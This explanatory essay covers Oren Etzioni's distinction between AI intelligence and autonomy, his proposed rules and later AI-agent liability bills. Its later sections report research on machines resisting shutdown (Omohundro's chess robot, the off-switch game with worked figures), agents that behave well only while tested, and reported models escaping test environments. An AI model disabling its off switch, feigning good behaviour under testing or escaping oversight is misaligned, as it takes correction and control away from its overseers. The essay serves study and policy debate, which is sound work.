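# Oren Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy in AI

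## What Etzioni means by intelligence and autonomy

Oren Etzioni is an American computer scientist who argues that people who fear a takeover by artificial intelligence (AI) confuse a machine's intelligence with its autonomy. In his view, a machine can be very good at solving problems and still do only what people direct it to do. He joined the computer science faculty of the University of Washington in 1991, according to a University of Waterloo biography. In 2014 he became the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle funded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen.

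That year the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI might end the human race, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what could follow if machines became far more capable than people. All three described an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Etzioni answered Musk and Hawking in an essay later that year, and by 2016 he was also arguing against Bostrom by name. He objected that Bostrom relied on opinion surveys of AI researchers to judge when human-level AI might arrive, and ran his own survey in reply, according to MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

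### The calculator argument

In a 2014 essay for the online magazine Backchannel, Etzioni wrote that the popular dystopian picture of AI is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He wrote that expecting AI to start acting on wishes of its own "is like saying a calculator will start making its own calculations". Etzioni lists the essay on his University of Washington page as *AI Won't Exterminate Us — it Will Empower Us*. Both quotations are among the extracts in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*.

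Etzioni denies that a machine will develop goals of its own just because it is intelligent. He is disputing the second step of the takeover story, in which engineers build a machine that outperforms people, the machine develops its own goals, and it achieves them because it is more intelligent than everyone else. A calculator a million times faster than last year's model still does nothing until someone presses a key.

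In the essay, Etzioni said that so many people find the story natural because they fear becoming irrelevant. He and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, gave a better explanation in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. People expect trouble when inmates leave jail or parents leave teenagers unsupervised, because the inmates and teenagers already had desires that somebody was holding in check. Machines, they wrote, "have no goals or motivations of their own", however smart they become, so removing supervision doesn't free any such desires. Etzioni made the point again in *Why Stereo Systems Won't Turn into the Death Star* (Pasovsky, 2018), saying that fearing AI is a little like fearing that a stereo with automatic controls will become the Death Star. He added that anyone who has written code knows how hard it is to get code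 to do anything at all.

Etzioni usually combined the calculator argument with one about timing. In 2014 he pointed out that software could not pass a fourth-grade science test. In 2016 he told the interviewer for Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* that the existential risks Musk talked about were "decades away if not centuries away". The timing argument weakens as the technology advances, but the calculator argument, if it works at all, applies to a machine of any ability, so it is the one that matters here. Etzioni did not always hold to it. In the same interview he granted that over a thousand years AI could conceivably spell doom for the human race, saying "Absolutely it's possible." If greater intelligence never gives a machine purposes, it isn't obvious why more time would make this possible. He may have meant that people might misuse the technology or build purposes into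 it, but he didn't say.

### The two-by-two table

Etzioni set out the distinction more fully in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017), a lecture he gave at the Stevens Institute of Technology in October 2017, a month after proposing rules for AI in The New York Times. He called intelligence and autonomy "orthogonal notions", meaning that you can't infer how much of one a system has from how much it has of the other. By intelligence he meant, for this purpose, how well a system performs a task or solves a problem.

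He then drew a table with four cells and filled two of them. He put a group of teenagers drinking on a Saturday night under high autonomy and low intelligence. Under high intelligence and next to no autonomy he put AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. The version below keeps those two entries and adds others in italics, placed where they seem to belong based on his descriptions. The hammer comes from a paper he wrote with his father, *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2017), which uses it as the example of a tool with no autonomy.

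| | Low intelligence | High intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **High autonomy** | Drunk teenagers; *computer viruses* | *Etzioni's seven-year-old son* |
| **Low autonomy** | *A hammer* | AlphaGo; *self-driving cars* |

AlphaGo is free only to choose its next move. Etzioni told the audience that it cannot decide to play a different game and does not even know that it won. Computer viruses are the opposite. They are not intelligent, but they do damage because they copy themselves and spread across the internet.

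Etzioni's most serious example was weapons. He said a weapon that could launch itself, fly halfway across the world and kill somebody is "the stuff of nightmares" because it would make a life-or-death decision with no human involved. "The intelligence is not the problem," he said. "It's the autonomy." He used self-driving cars as a reassuring example. They may become much better drivers than people, he said, but they don't decide where to go, and a hundred of them won't band together and seize the White House.

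Neither intelligence nor autonomy guarantees the other, since AlphaGo is brilliant at Go without acting for itself and a computer virus can spread on its own without being clever. This contradicts the view that being intelligent simply means having a will of one's own. These examples don't settle whether intelligence and autonomy tend to increase together as engineers build more general machines. AlphaGo is a poor guide to that question because it lacks the ability to play poker, which is enough to explain why it doesn't.

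Etzioni called his seven-year-old son more autonomous than any AI system, and his evidence was that the boy can cross the street, speak English and understand it. But these are abilities, and a year earlier Etzioni had told Scientific American that crossing the street, playing Go and making a decent omelet illustrate the variety that marks human *intelligence*. If a wide range of abilities counts towards autonomy, a machine gains autonomy simply by learning to do more things, and intelligence and autonomy are no longer independent. The distinction works better if breadth of ability counts towards intelligence only, as Etzioni treated it in 2016.

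### Two senses of autonomy

Even with that correction, Etzioni uses "autonomy" in two senses in the lecture. In the remark about cars and the White House and in the calculator comparison, it means having goals of one's own. In the virus and weapon examples, it means acting without a person's approval. This division is an interpretation of his examples, and he does not make it himself in the lecture.

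Etzioni's examples work only if autonomy has both meanings. If it always meant acting without approval, the calculator comparison would fail, because a great deal of software, including the virus he cites, runs without anyone approving its steps. If it always meant having goals of one's own, he could not blame the nightmare on the self-launching weapon's autonomy, because on his account no machine has its own goals. His claim that takeover fears are mistaken therefore depends on machines lacking goals, while his claim about where the danger lies depends on people letting machines act without approval.

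A system can act without approval even if it has no goals of its own. A computer virus, for example, keeps copying itself without further instructions, but the person who wrote it chose its purpose. Etzioni and Etzioni accept that this is true of weapons. In their view, even a weapon that picks its own targets on a mission nobody can abort is limited to the mission that a human set. Conversely, a prisoner has goals but needs permission to leave the room. People usually have both their own goals and the freedom to act without approval, which is why the released inmate is worrying and why it is easy to hear one meaning when a speaker intends the other.

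Etzioni and Etzioni cite a similar, earlier distinction by the military ethicist George Lucas, who complained in 2013 that debates about machine ethics confuse machine autonomy with moral autonomy. A Roomba vacuum cleaner and a Patriot missile both carry out their missions and adapt to surprises with little human oversight, but neither can abandon its mission on moral grounds. Lucas's moral autonomy is narrower than having goals of one's own, since an agent might also drop its task for selfish reasons or for no good reason. The same paper includes an example closer to that broader idea from the software entrepreneur Brad Templeton, in which a robot will be truly autonomous the day its owner tells it to go to work and it goes to the beach.

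Most of what the Etzionis wrote about *degrees* of autonomy in 2017 concerns approval and not goals. They describe a continuum that starts with the hammer. A basic satellite navigation system, which compares a few routes by a rule its programmers chose, has a very small measure of autonomy, and one that picks up news of an accident and reroutes the driver has more. At no point on the continuum does the device pick the destination. Their three levels of autonomy for weapons, in the Issues in Science and Technology article, work the same way:

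- With a human in the loop, as in Israel's Iron Dome, a person must command the choice of target and the use of force.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon may select and fire by itself but a person can override it. They give the example of a South Korean sentry robot on the border with the North.
- A fully autonomous weapon operates with no human input at all.

The levels differ in how much say a person has before the weapon fires, but at every level its makers set the weapon's purpose.

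Etzioni's usage varies somewhat, however. In a 2017 *Military Review* article on autonomous weapons, the Etzionis define autonomy as a machine's ability to decide and act on its own deliberations, "beyond the instructions and parameters of its producers", as given in The Atlas Society's *Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni, "Pros and Cons of Autonomous Weapons"*. Acting on its own deliberations is a matter of approval, but going beyond its producers' instructions sounds more like Templeton's robot on its way to the beach. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019), think most people picture an autonomous agent as one that "sets its own agenda", and that this picture is what makes autonomous machines frightening. They prefer an older philosophical sense of the word, which Etzioni doesn't use, in which a truly autonomous agent has to be ethical.

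The self-driving car shows why it is useful to separate the senses of autonomy. Etzioni treats it as low in autonomy because the passenger chooses the destination. But the car brakes, steers and changes lanes without anyone approving each move, and by that measure it has a good deal of autonomy. He evidently recognized this, since he told Scientific American that he would be uncomfortable in a car with no steering wheel or brake pedal, a concern unrelated to who chooses the destination.

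Etzioni and Etzioni also describe a case that falls between the two senses. A driverless car that learns from experience, they wrote, might start with an instruction to keep to the speed limit, observe that other cars exceed it, and conclude that it should speed too. They mention a Tesla that was nine miles an hour over the limit in a fatal crash in 2016, but they offer no evidence that it had learned to speed from other cars. A car that learned to speed this way would have no new goal, since it would still be taking its passenger to the address she gave, but it would be breaking a rule its makers set. The calculator argument doesn't rule out this behaviour, because it is about machines that develop desires. Etzioni's remedy is for people to constrain and reprogram the car, as they would any malfunctioning tool.

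### Capability and the connection to action

Etzioni's view is most persuasive when it rests on the claim that capability does nothing until someone connects it to action, which requires no prediction about what machines might come to want. He hoped that Semantic Scholar, his institute's search engine for scientific papers, might lead to a program that reads thousands of cancer papers and suggests a possible treatment to a medical researcher. Even if such a program became ten times as good, it would change nothing in the world until the researcher acted on its suggestion. People decide whether to give a system control of a car, a bank account or a missile, and they can decide differently for different systems. On this view, someone worried about AI should pay attention mainly to those decisions and much less to the software's ability.

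He also held that more intelligence often makes a system safer. His examples in the Stevens lecture were mostly of human failure: tired doctors who miss things, his 17-year-old texting at the wheel, and more than 30,000 deaths a year on American highways. A car that brakes when its driver falls asleep is more intelligent than one that doesn't, but the driver still chooses the route. He made the same case about weapons, where better target recognition could prevent some of the mistakes that kill civilians.

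That last example was a hope in 2017, and Etzioni offered no data for it. According to The Atlas Society's summary of the Military Review article, he and his father also set out the opposing case, that people are better than machines at telling civilians from combatants. But a weapon that cannot tell the two apart has too little intelligence, in Etzioni's sense. Making it less capable would not help the civilians, but a better classifier or a rule that a person must approve the shot might.

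## What Etzioni would regulate, and rules aimed at autonomy itself

Etzioni proposed his rules in a New York Times op-ed in September 2017, soon after Musk had urged American governors to regulate AI "before it's too late". He called Musk's view alarmist but agreed that AI raised real concerns about weapons, jobs and privacy. He wanted governments to regulate the "tangible impact" of AI systems, such as the safety of driverless cars, and to leave research alone. He argued that AI is too "amorphous" and moves too fast for a law to define it and rein it in, and that if Americans slowed down, countries like China would overtake them.

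The China argument is a reason against one country slowing down alone, but Etzioni did not discuss an agreement among several. He didn't think such agreements hopeless in general, since earlier that year he and his father had thought it worth exploring whether Russia, China and North Korea would join a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Musk was also asking for less than a slowdown. Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark (2017) of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, pointed out that Musk wanted an agency that would first "gain insight" into AI activity and only then write safety rules.

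### Three rules and the reasons for them

Etzioni drew on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics (1942), which require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them, and protect itself, in that order of priority. He found the laws elegant but vague about what counts as harm, and he wanted rules with a more concrete basis. In the Stevens lecture, he imagined asking an assistant on his laptop to free up disk space, only for it to delete a dataset that had taken years to assemble and had no backup. The assistant would have obeyed his order, but it would have needed common sense to recognize the harm, and no machine then had that.

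His first rule is that an AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator, whether the operator is a private person, a company or a government. He didn't want AI to manipulate stock prices or drive through red lights, or the FBI to release systems that entrap people. He also wanted to amend the common law so that "My A.I. did it" would be no excuse, even if the owner claimed they could not understand or anticipate what the system did. In an ordinary negligence case, defendants have a defence if a careful person would not have foreseen the harm. Etzioni would remove that defence, which would move the law towards strict liability, or responsibility without fault, though he doesn't use the term.

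The second rule is that an AI system must disclose that it is not human. Etzioni's main example was Jill Watson, a bot that worked as a teaching assistant on an online course at Georgia Tech in 2016 and fooled the students. He also mentioned a fake video in which Barack Obama seemed to speak words that researchers had added.

Under the third rule, a system may not keep or disclose confidential information without explicit approval from whoever supplied it. Etzioni proposed this because AI systems are exceptionally good at drawing out, recording and analysing information. A smart speaker picks up a household's conversations, a child may confide in a talking doll, and a robot vacuum cleaner maps the home.

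Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who writes about AI ethics, thought this last rule was the most important of the three but did not go far enough. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that the Times did not print, Hibbard (2017) argued that AI will need full information about people to benefit them, and that the same information will allow it to manipulate them. He wanted people to control how a system uses their information, which would require the system's makers to disclose its purpose and methods. Etzioni's rule covers keeping information and passing it on, but not using it, so a company could use what a customer had willingly told its assistant to steer her purchases without breaking the rule.

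### How far the op-ed is about autonomy

None of the three rules in Etzioni's op-ed limits autonomy in either of his senses, having goals of one's own or acting without approval. A chatbot that only answers questions has to identify itself and protect confidential information just as a mobile robot does. The op-ed also doesn't distinguish intelligence from autonomy or call AI a tool. It therefore gives little support for summarizing his policy as "regulate autonomy, not intelligence", although the Stevens lecture might suggest that summary.

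Etzioni comes closer to regulating autonomy itself in a sentence before the rules, where he writes that nobody should weaponize AI and that every system must have an "impregnable" off switch. Such a switch would give people a reliable way to stop a system while it is running, though existential-risk researchers doubt it would work. It wouldn't restrict what the system may do without approval.

Etzioni connects the rules to his distinction through responsibility. In the *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni* (2018), given on 14 February, he told the Subcommittee on Information Technology of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform to distinguish intelligence from autonomy. He also said that the law should attach clear responsibility to a person because AI is "a tool not a mask". If a machine has no purposes of its own, somebody must have chosen to use it for whatever it was doing,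 and the law can hold that person responsible.

The responsibility rule doesn't really depend on this premise, however, and would still make sense if Etzioni were wrong about machines and goals. The law already holds people responsible for their dogs, which plainly have desires of their own, and employers responsible for what employees do on the job. The rule's weakness is that courts award damages only after the harm, and only if the victim can sue and the defendant can pay. The prospect of paying may make companies more careful beforehand, but no court could compensate anyone for the catastrophe Musk had in mind.

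### Guardians, weapons and later versions

Etzioni had already argued for limits on autonomy in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), written with his father. They proposed "AI Guardians", programs that would check whether other AI systems had strayed from their programmers' guidelines and correct them if they had. They argued that guardians were needed because systems that keep learning after their release may drift, their workings are often too opaque for a person to inspect, and they increasingly make choices on their own. An interrogator program might work out why a company's drones keep crashing, and a monitor in a driverless car might stop it from learning to speed. People would keep the final say over both the guardians and the systems they watch, all of which should have an off switch and none of which "should be completely autonomous".

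That last clause is the closest Etzioni comes to a general rule about autonomy, but it is hard to reconcile with the calculator argument. The Etzionis wrote that operational systems may act "in defiance of" their programmers' guidelines, and that a guardian must be capable enough that the systems it oversees do not outwit it. They compared a guardian to a household circuit breaker, which is much simpler than the wiring it protects. But a circuit breaker can be simple because wiring never adapts to get around it, so the comparison is too reassuring if the systems might outwit their guardian.

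For weapons, the Etzionis proposed a rule that depends on the degree of autonomy. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, they wrote that it would be sensible to pause the development of killing machines until nations agreed on limits, and they suggested banning at least the fully autonomous kind. They admitted that the line would be hard to draw, since all software that uses algorithms has some autonomy. They also proposed equipping weapons with guardians that could prevent the weapons from targeting schools and mosques and stop a strike if a child ran into the target area.

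Etzioni was less consistent about weapons when he wrote alone. He told Congress that he feared powerful AI weapons in the hands of rogue nations and terrorists more than in those of the American military, and that the country benefited from "healthy competition". Ten months later he made "Don't weaponize AI" the first of five guidelines in *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* (2018), an article for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. The other four, which did not include the off switch, were the three rules from the op-ed and a rule that AI must not increase existing bias. A model trained on past loan decisions, for example, may strengthen a lender's prejudice as well as reproduce it. Etzioni had also presented the bias rule to Congress, explaining that he left it out of the op-ed partly for lack of space.

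In the 2018 article, Etzioni also preferred that existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the rules, and thought a single AI regulator "would probably be unworkable". He held that if his driverless car crashed, he would be responsible at first, and the manufacturer would share the blame in proportion to any defect. He believed a well-developed body of law could handle such cases, although a year earlier he had wanted to amend the common law. The magazine printed an opposing article co-written by Adam Thierer, who wanted regulators to allow AI innovation "the greatest space", according to CACM's *point counterpoint on ai regulation* (2018).

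Others thought Etzioni was asking for too little. Replying to the Etzionis in *Eyes on AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), a scholar at the Hastings Center and Yale agreed that distant existential risks did not justify regulating all AI development, but called existing laws and agencies "sadly inadequate" and wanted someone to monitor research and decide which innovations were fit to deploy.

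Etzioni stated the research exemption most clearly in August 2023, at a conference of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. In the transcript, *AI - Separating Hype from Reality* (2023), he distinguishes research from deployment and says that research should proceed "relatively unfettered", because attempts to regulate stem-cell research had done harm. He also distinguishes the broad technology from its applications. He gives weapons that kill without a human in the loop as an example of an application that needs serious thought, and adds that some less dramatic applications matter just as much. He also asked who would be liable if ChatGPT gave someone instructions for making a bioweapon, and left the question open. His 2017 rule held the operator responsible, but a chatbot's operator could be the person typing or the company running it. Under that rule, neither could use "My AI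 did it" as an excuse, but it doesn't settle how to divide the blame between them.

### Rules that turn on how a system acts

Several later proposals target autonomy directly. Most concern AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human input.

In April 2024, when commercial agents were still rudimentary, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell published *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* in the journal Science. They wanted governments to ban developers from building agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do, above a certain level of capability, and to control the resources needed to build them. They did not trust testing to find the dangerous ones, since a capable agent might behave well only while it was being tested. The ban would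 cover any agent that combined long-range planning with high capability, whatever its purpose, and would apply during the research that Etzioni wanted to leave unrestricted.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ranked systems solely by how much control a person hands over. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs new code beyond any limits that people set in advance. They opposed building systems at the highest level because they thought the risk to people rises with each level. Autonomy here means acting without approval, and their argument doesn't require machines to have goals of their own. The highest level is hard to define. Many coding assistants routinely write and run programs,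 and whether they belong at that level depends largely on what counts as a limit set in advance.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, asked the government to recall AI agents already on sale until companies had fixed them. *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026), written after a newspaper report about incidents involving Anthropic's agents, compares such agents to a car with defective brakes. The recall would cover agents that have both an open-ended task and internet access, but Marcus doesn't define "open-ended". Etzioni could accept this kind of remedy, since he had likened AI regulation to the rules that protect drivers from exploding air bags. But he would regulate by field of use, such as transport or medicine, whereas Marcus would recall an agent that books holidays along with one that administers a bank's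 servers, if both are open-ended and online.

The philosopher Robert Trumbull (2026) argued in *An ethicist's take* that companies and policymakers should decide in advance what an agent may not treat as a tool for reaching its goal.

The two proposals in Congress closest to Etzioni's first rule concern liability, and neither has become law. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

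The SAFE draft would put much of the 2017 rule into statute, since an unintended action is the kind of case in which someone might use "the AI did it" as an excuse. The draft would hold the developer liable, whereas the op-ed referred to the operator. It targets frontier models, the most capable ones, so capability largely determines which developers it covers. Those developers would then be liable for what their models did, whatever the field of use. Autonomy matters indirectly, since a model that only gives advice has few ways to act against a third party.

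The rest of the draft bill departs from Etzioni's proposals. It would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, the sort of body he thought unworkable. It would also leave stronger state laws in force, although he had told Congress that federal rules should prevent a patchwork of state ones. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, could require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. On that reading, the bill would regulate both autonomy and intelligence at the research stage, where Etzioni wanted to regulate neither.

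The sponsors reach back that far because AI models can now do harm before a product launch. Sara Jacobs, one of the three, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Europeans have been having the same argument since a proposed EU directive on AI liability was withdrawn. Jahangir (2026) observed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the incidents have raised the question of who is responsible when a system does damage during testing. Etzioni's responsibility rule can cover such a case if the developer counts as the operator, but his line between research and deployment cannot, because an agent that escapes from a test does its damage before anyone deploys it.

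## Why existential-risk researchers reject the argument

Etzioni's main critics accept that intelligence alone gives a machine no wishes of its own, but they deny that this makes it safe. People routinely give machines goals, and a very capable machine could do great harm while pursuing a badly chosen one.

### Goals that people supply

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review in November 2016. They argued that the risk comes from running an optimization process, a system that searches for whatever best achieves an objective, that is more intelligent than the people who specified the objective. Such a system may do things that nobody predicted and that can't be undone. They wrote that the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness", and credited the mathematician Norbert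 Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960.

Most of Dafoe and Russell's article was about Etzioni's survey, which asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. In the survey, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", and Etzioni took this as evidence that few of them saw a threat. Russell had chosen that answer himself. He and Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni never asked about a threat, whereas Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about one. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

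In his published response, Etzioni apologized for quoting a researcher who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and defended his survey as "unique data". He acknowledged that they still differed on the details and added that "time will tell", but he didn't answer the point about objectives.

The disk-space example from Etzioni's own lecture illustrates that point, because the assistant that deletes his files has no goals of its own and is only carrying out his order.

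The example goes back to *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), in which a software robot that has to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. Another robot fills a pothole and leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. To prevent this kind of harm, Daniel Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of constraint to a planner, a program that works out a series of actions leading from the present state to a goal.

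A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that no action may newly violate, and it overrides orders. For instance, it might require that every file either still exist or have a copy on tape. Before adding an action to its plan, the planner checks each of the action's effects against each constraint. If the action would delete a paper that isn't on tape, the planner has four possible responses:

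- It can go ahead if the effect was already true at the start. This doesn't apply, because the paper exists.
- If the effect occurs only under some condition, it can make sure that the condition is false. The delete command has no such condition.
- It can change something else so that the constraint still holds, here by copying the paper to tape first.
- It can drop the action and look for another way to free up space.

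A "restore" constraint is weaker than a dont-disturb constraint. It lets the planner disturb something while it works as long as it puts things back afterwards, for example by recompressing files it had to open. An order takes priority over restoring things, but not over a dont-disturb constraint.

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the planner knows everything relevant about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. They admitted they didn't know how to relax these assumptions. The planner also protects only what somebody has thought to list, so it might save the papers and delete the photographs. Still, twenty years before the calculator essay, Etzioni was asking how to stop machines from harming people while obeying them, a concern close to Dafoe and Russell's.

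Etzioni could reply that the disk assistant does harm because it is too stupid, and that a machine with common sense would know nobody wants to lose years of data. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing people. Russell answered in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the machine might understand those problems and still carry on, because its objective gives them no weight.

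Russell was relying on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) sets out in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the thesis, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. Etzioni used the word "orthogonal" to describe intelligence and autonomy, meaning that a system can be intelligent without acting autonomously. His claim is compatible with Bostrom's that intelligence doesn't determine which goals an agent has.

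Etzioni and Bostrom share the premise that making a machine more intelligent doesn't change its goals. To explain Bostrom's thesis, Russell says that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17, an example that also fits Etzioni's argument. Etzioni concludes that more intelligence won't give a machine bad goals, while Bostrom concludes that it won't remove bad goals the machine already has. But Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how often engineers who train a machine to follow instructions will end up with one that understands what they meant and ignores it.

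This objection concerns autonomy in the sense of having one's own goals. Existential-risk researchers accept that the machine has no such goals, but they deny that this makes people safe, and they are right on that point. The calculator argument rules out a machine that invents a purpose, but the disk assistant could do harm with only the purpose Etzioni gave it.

### Whether people could switch it off

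Etzioni wanted an off switch on every system because a machine that misreads its orders is a smaller problem if people can stop it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) argued that a powerful machine would try to prevent people from turning it off. For example, a robot built to play chess can't play once it is turned off, so being turned off is a very bad outcome by its own goal. He expected such a robot to also copy itself onto other machines, take resources, and treat any barrier as a problem to solve.

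Staying switched on is an instrumental goal for the robot because it helps with chess. Bostrom generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thought the word "drive" was misleading, since most people have good reason to file their taxes but feel no drive to do so. He also limited the argument for self-preservation to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. In Scientific American, Russell argued that even a robot sent only to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch. He later wrote that people could not "just switch it off" any more than they could beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares.

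Instrumental goals don't fit neatly into Etzioni's distinction. Nobody told the robot to stay on, but that goal follows from one that somebody gave it, so it isn't the robot's own. The goal of staying on matters more for the other sense of autonomy, acting without approval. Etzioni assumed that people decide how much a machine may do without asking them, but a machine that disables its off switch takes that decision away from them.

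In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, asked when a machine would do better to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot is designed to do whatever is best for a human but has incomplete information about what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off has a value of zero.

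Suppose the robot believes that an action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −15. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average. If the robot waits and the human knows the action's true value, she allows it when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. The difference of 4.5 is the expected loss her veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a human who always chooses correctly is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

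If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by waiting, and it loses something if the human might press the switch by mistake. The table extends the example to a human who sometimes makes the wrong choice.

| What the robot believes | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Error rate above which acting at once is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of +10, 30% chance of −15 | 2.5 | 7 | About 39% |
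| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −15 | 9.75 | 9.9 | About 1.5% |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 10 | Any error at all |

The unsure robot will defer even to a very unreliable human, while the confident one will defer only to a human who makes almost no mistakes. Sometimes people would want a machine not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They recommend making machines uncertain about their objectives, though they found that a machine that is too uncertain isn't much use.

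The result depends on strong assumptions. The robot's aim has to be the human's good, her choices have to match what is good for her, and waiting has to have no downside. She also has to be the robot's only source of information about what she wants. With another source, the authors note, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what she wants from that source, and then decide.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that the robot may gain little by asking. An assistant that is 90% sure its client will like a hotel expects 40 units of value from booking it outright and 40.5 from checking with her first. A bad phone line could cancel that gain. Neth adds that a machine designed to give extra weight to worst cases may do better by its own standards if it avoids information, because information can mislead.

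Giving the human more information doesn't reliably make a machine defer to them. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the machine always has reason to defer to a human who knows everything it knows, but telling a partly informed human more can make the machine defer less. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

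These results are about idealized agents, and several people have disputed whether they apply to real machines. Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, in *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), replied to Omohundro that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside its search space, the set of moves it considers. That is a good answer for AlphaGo, since a power switch isn't a move in Go, but a less good one for a program that can run commands on a server, because it may be able to change the command that would stop it.

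Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, questions how much follows from rationality alone. Gallow finds that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would still be biased towards some choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its current desires. The second bias is consistent with Bostrom's view. But Gallow's result is much weaker than Omohundro's forecast that almost every sufficiently powerful system would resist being turned off. Engineers don't pick goals at random, so the real tendency could be stronger or weaker than the one Gallow finds.

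Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if they are right, the coffee robot only has to keep its goal until the coffee arrives. A more practical reply from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which appears in *The Veto Variable* (2026), is that training which rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown could plausibly make deference stable. If so, engineers could train a machine to accept being switched off without first making it unsure of its goals.

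Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, set out the takeover argument premise by premise. The argument assumes a machine with a decisive advantage over people, goals that don't match human values, and instrumental goals that conflict with human interests, but it doesn't assume malice or consciousness. Vold and Harris conclude that the argument supports a risk of very low probability, which depends on what an advanced system would be motivated to do and on its power to change the world directly. Etzioni's case is strongest on that power, because people decide what to connect a system to.

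### Turning a tool into an agent

People worried about AI had already argued over whether those decisions would keep them safe. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. A tool AI gives answers or advice and leaves people to act. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" to maximize.

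The institute's researchers replied that tool AI has safety problems of its own. For instance, in the disk-space example, a tool that uses a badly chosen standard may rank the plan that deletes the dataset first, and the owner may approve it without noticing the deletion.

Others thought the gap between a tool and an agent was tiny. In 2014, SeekingEternity started a thread about Etzioni's essay on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. A commenter there, Kawoomba, wrote that a tool is one program loop away from being an agent. The loop prompts the tool for the next step, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats until the task is done. Kawoomba compared tools and agents to two different mathematical problems where a method of solving one converts easily into a method of solving the other.

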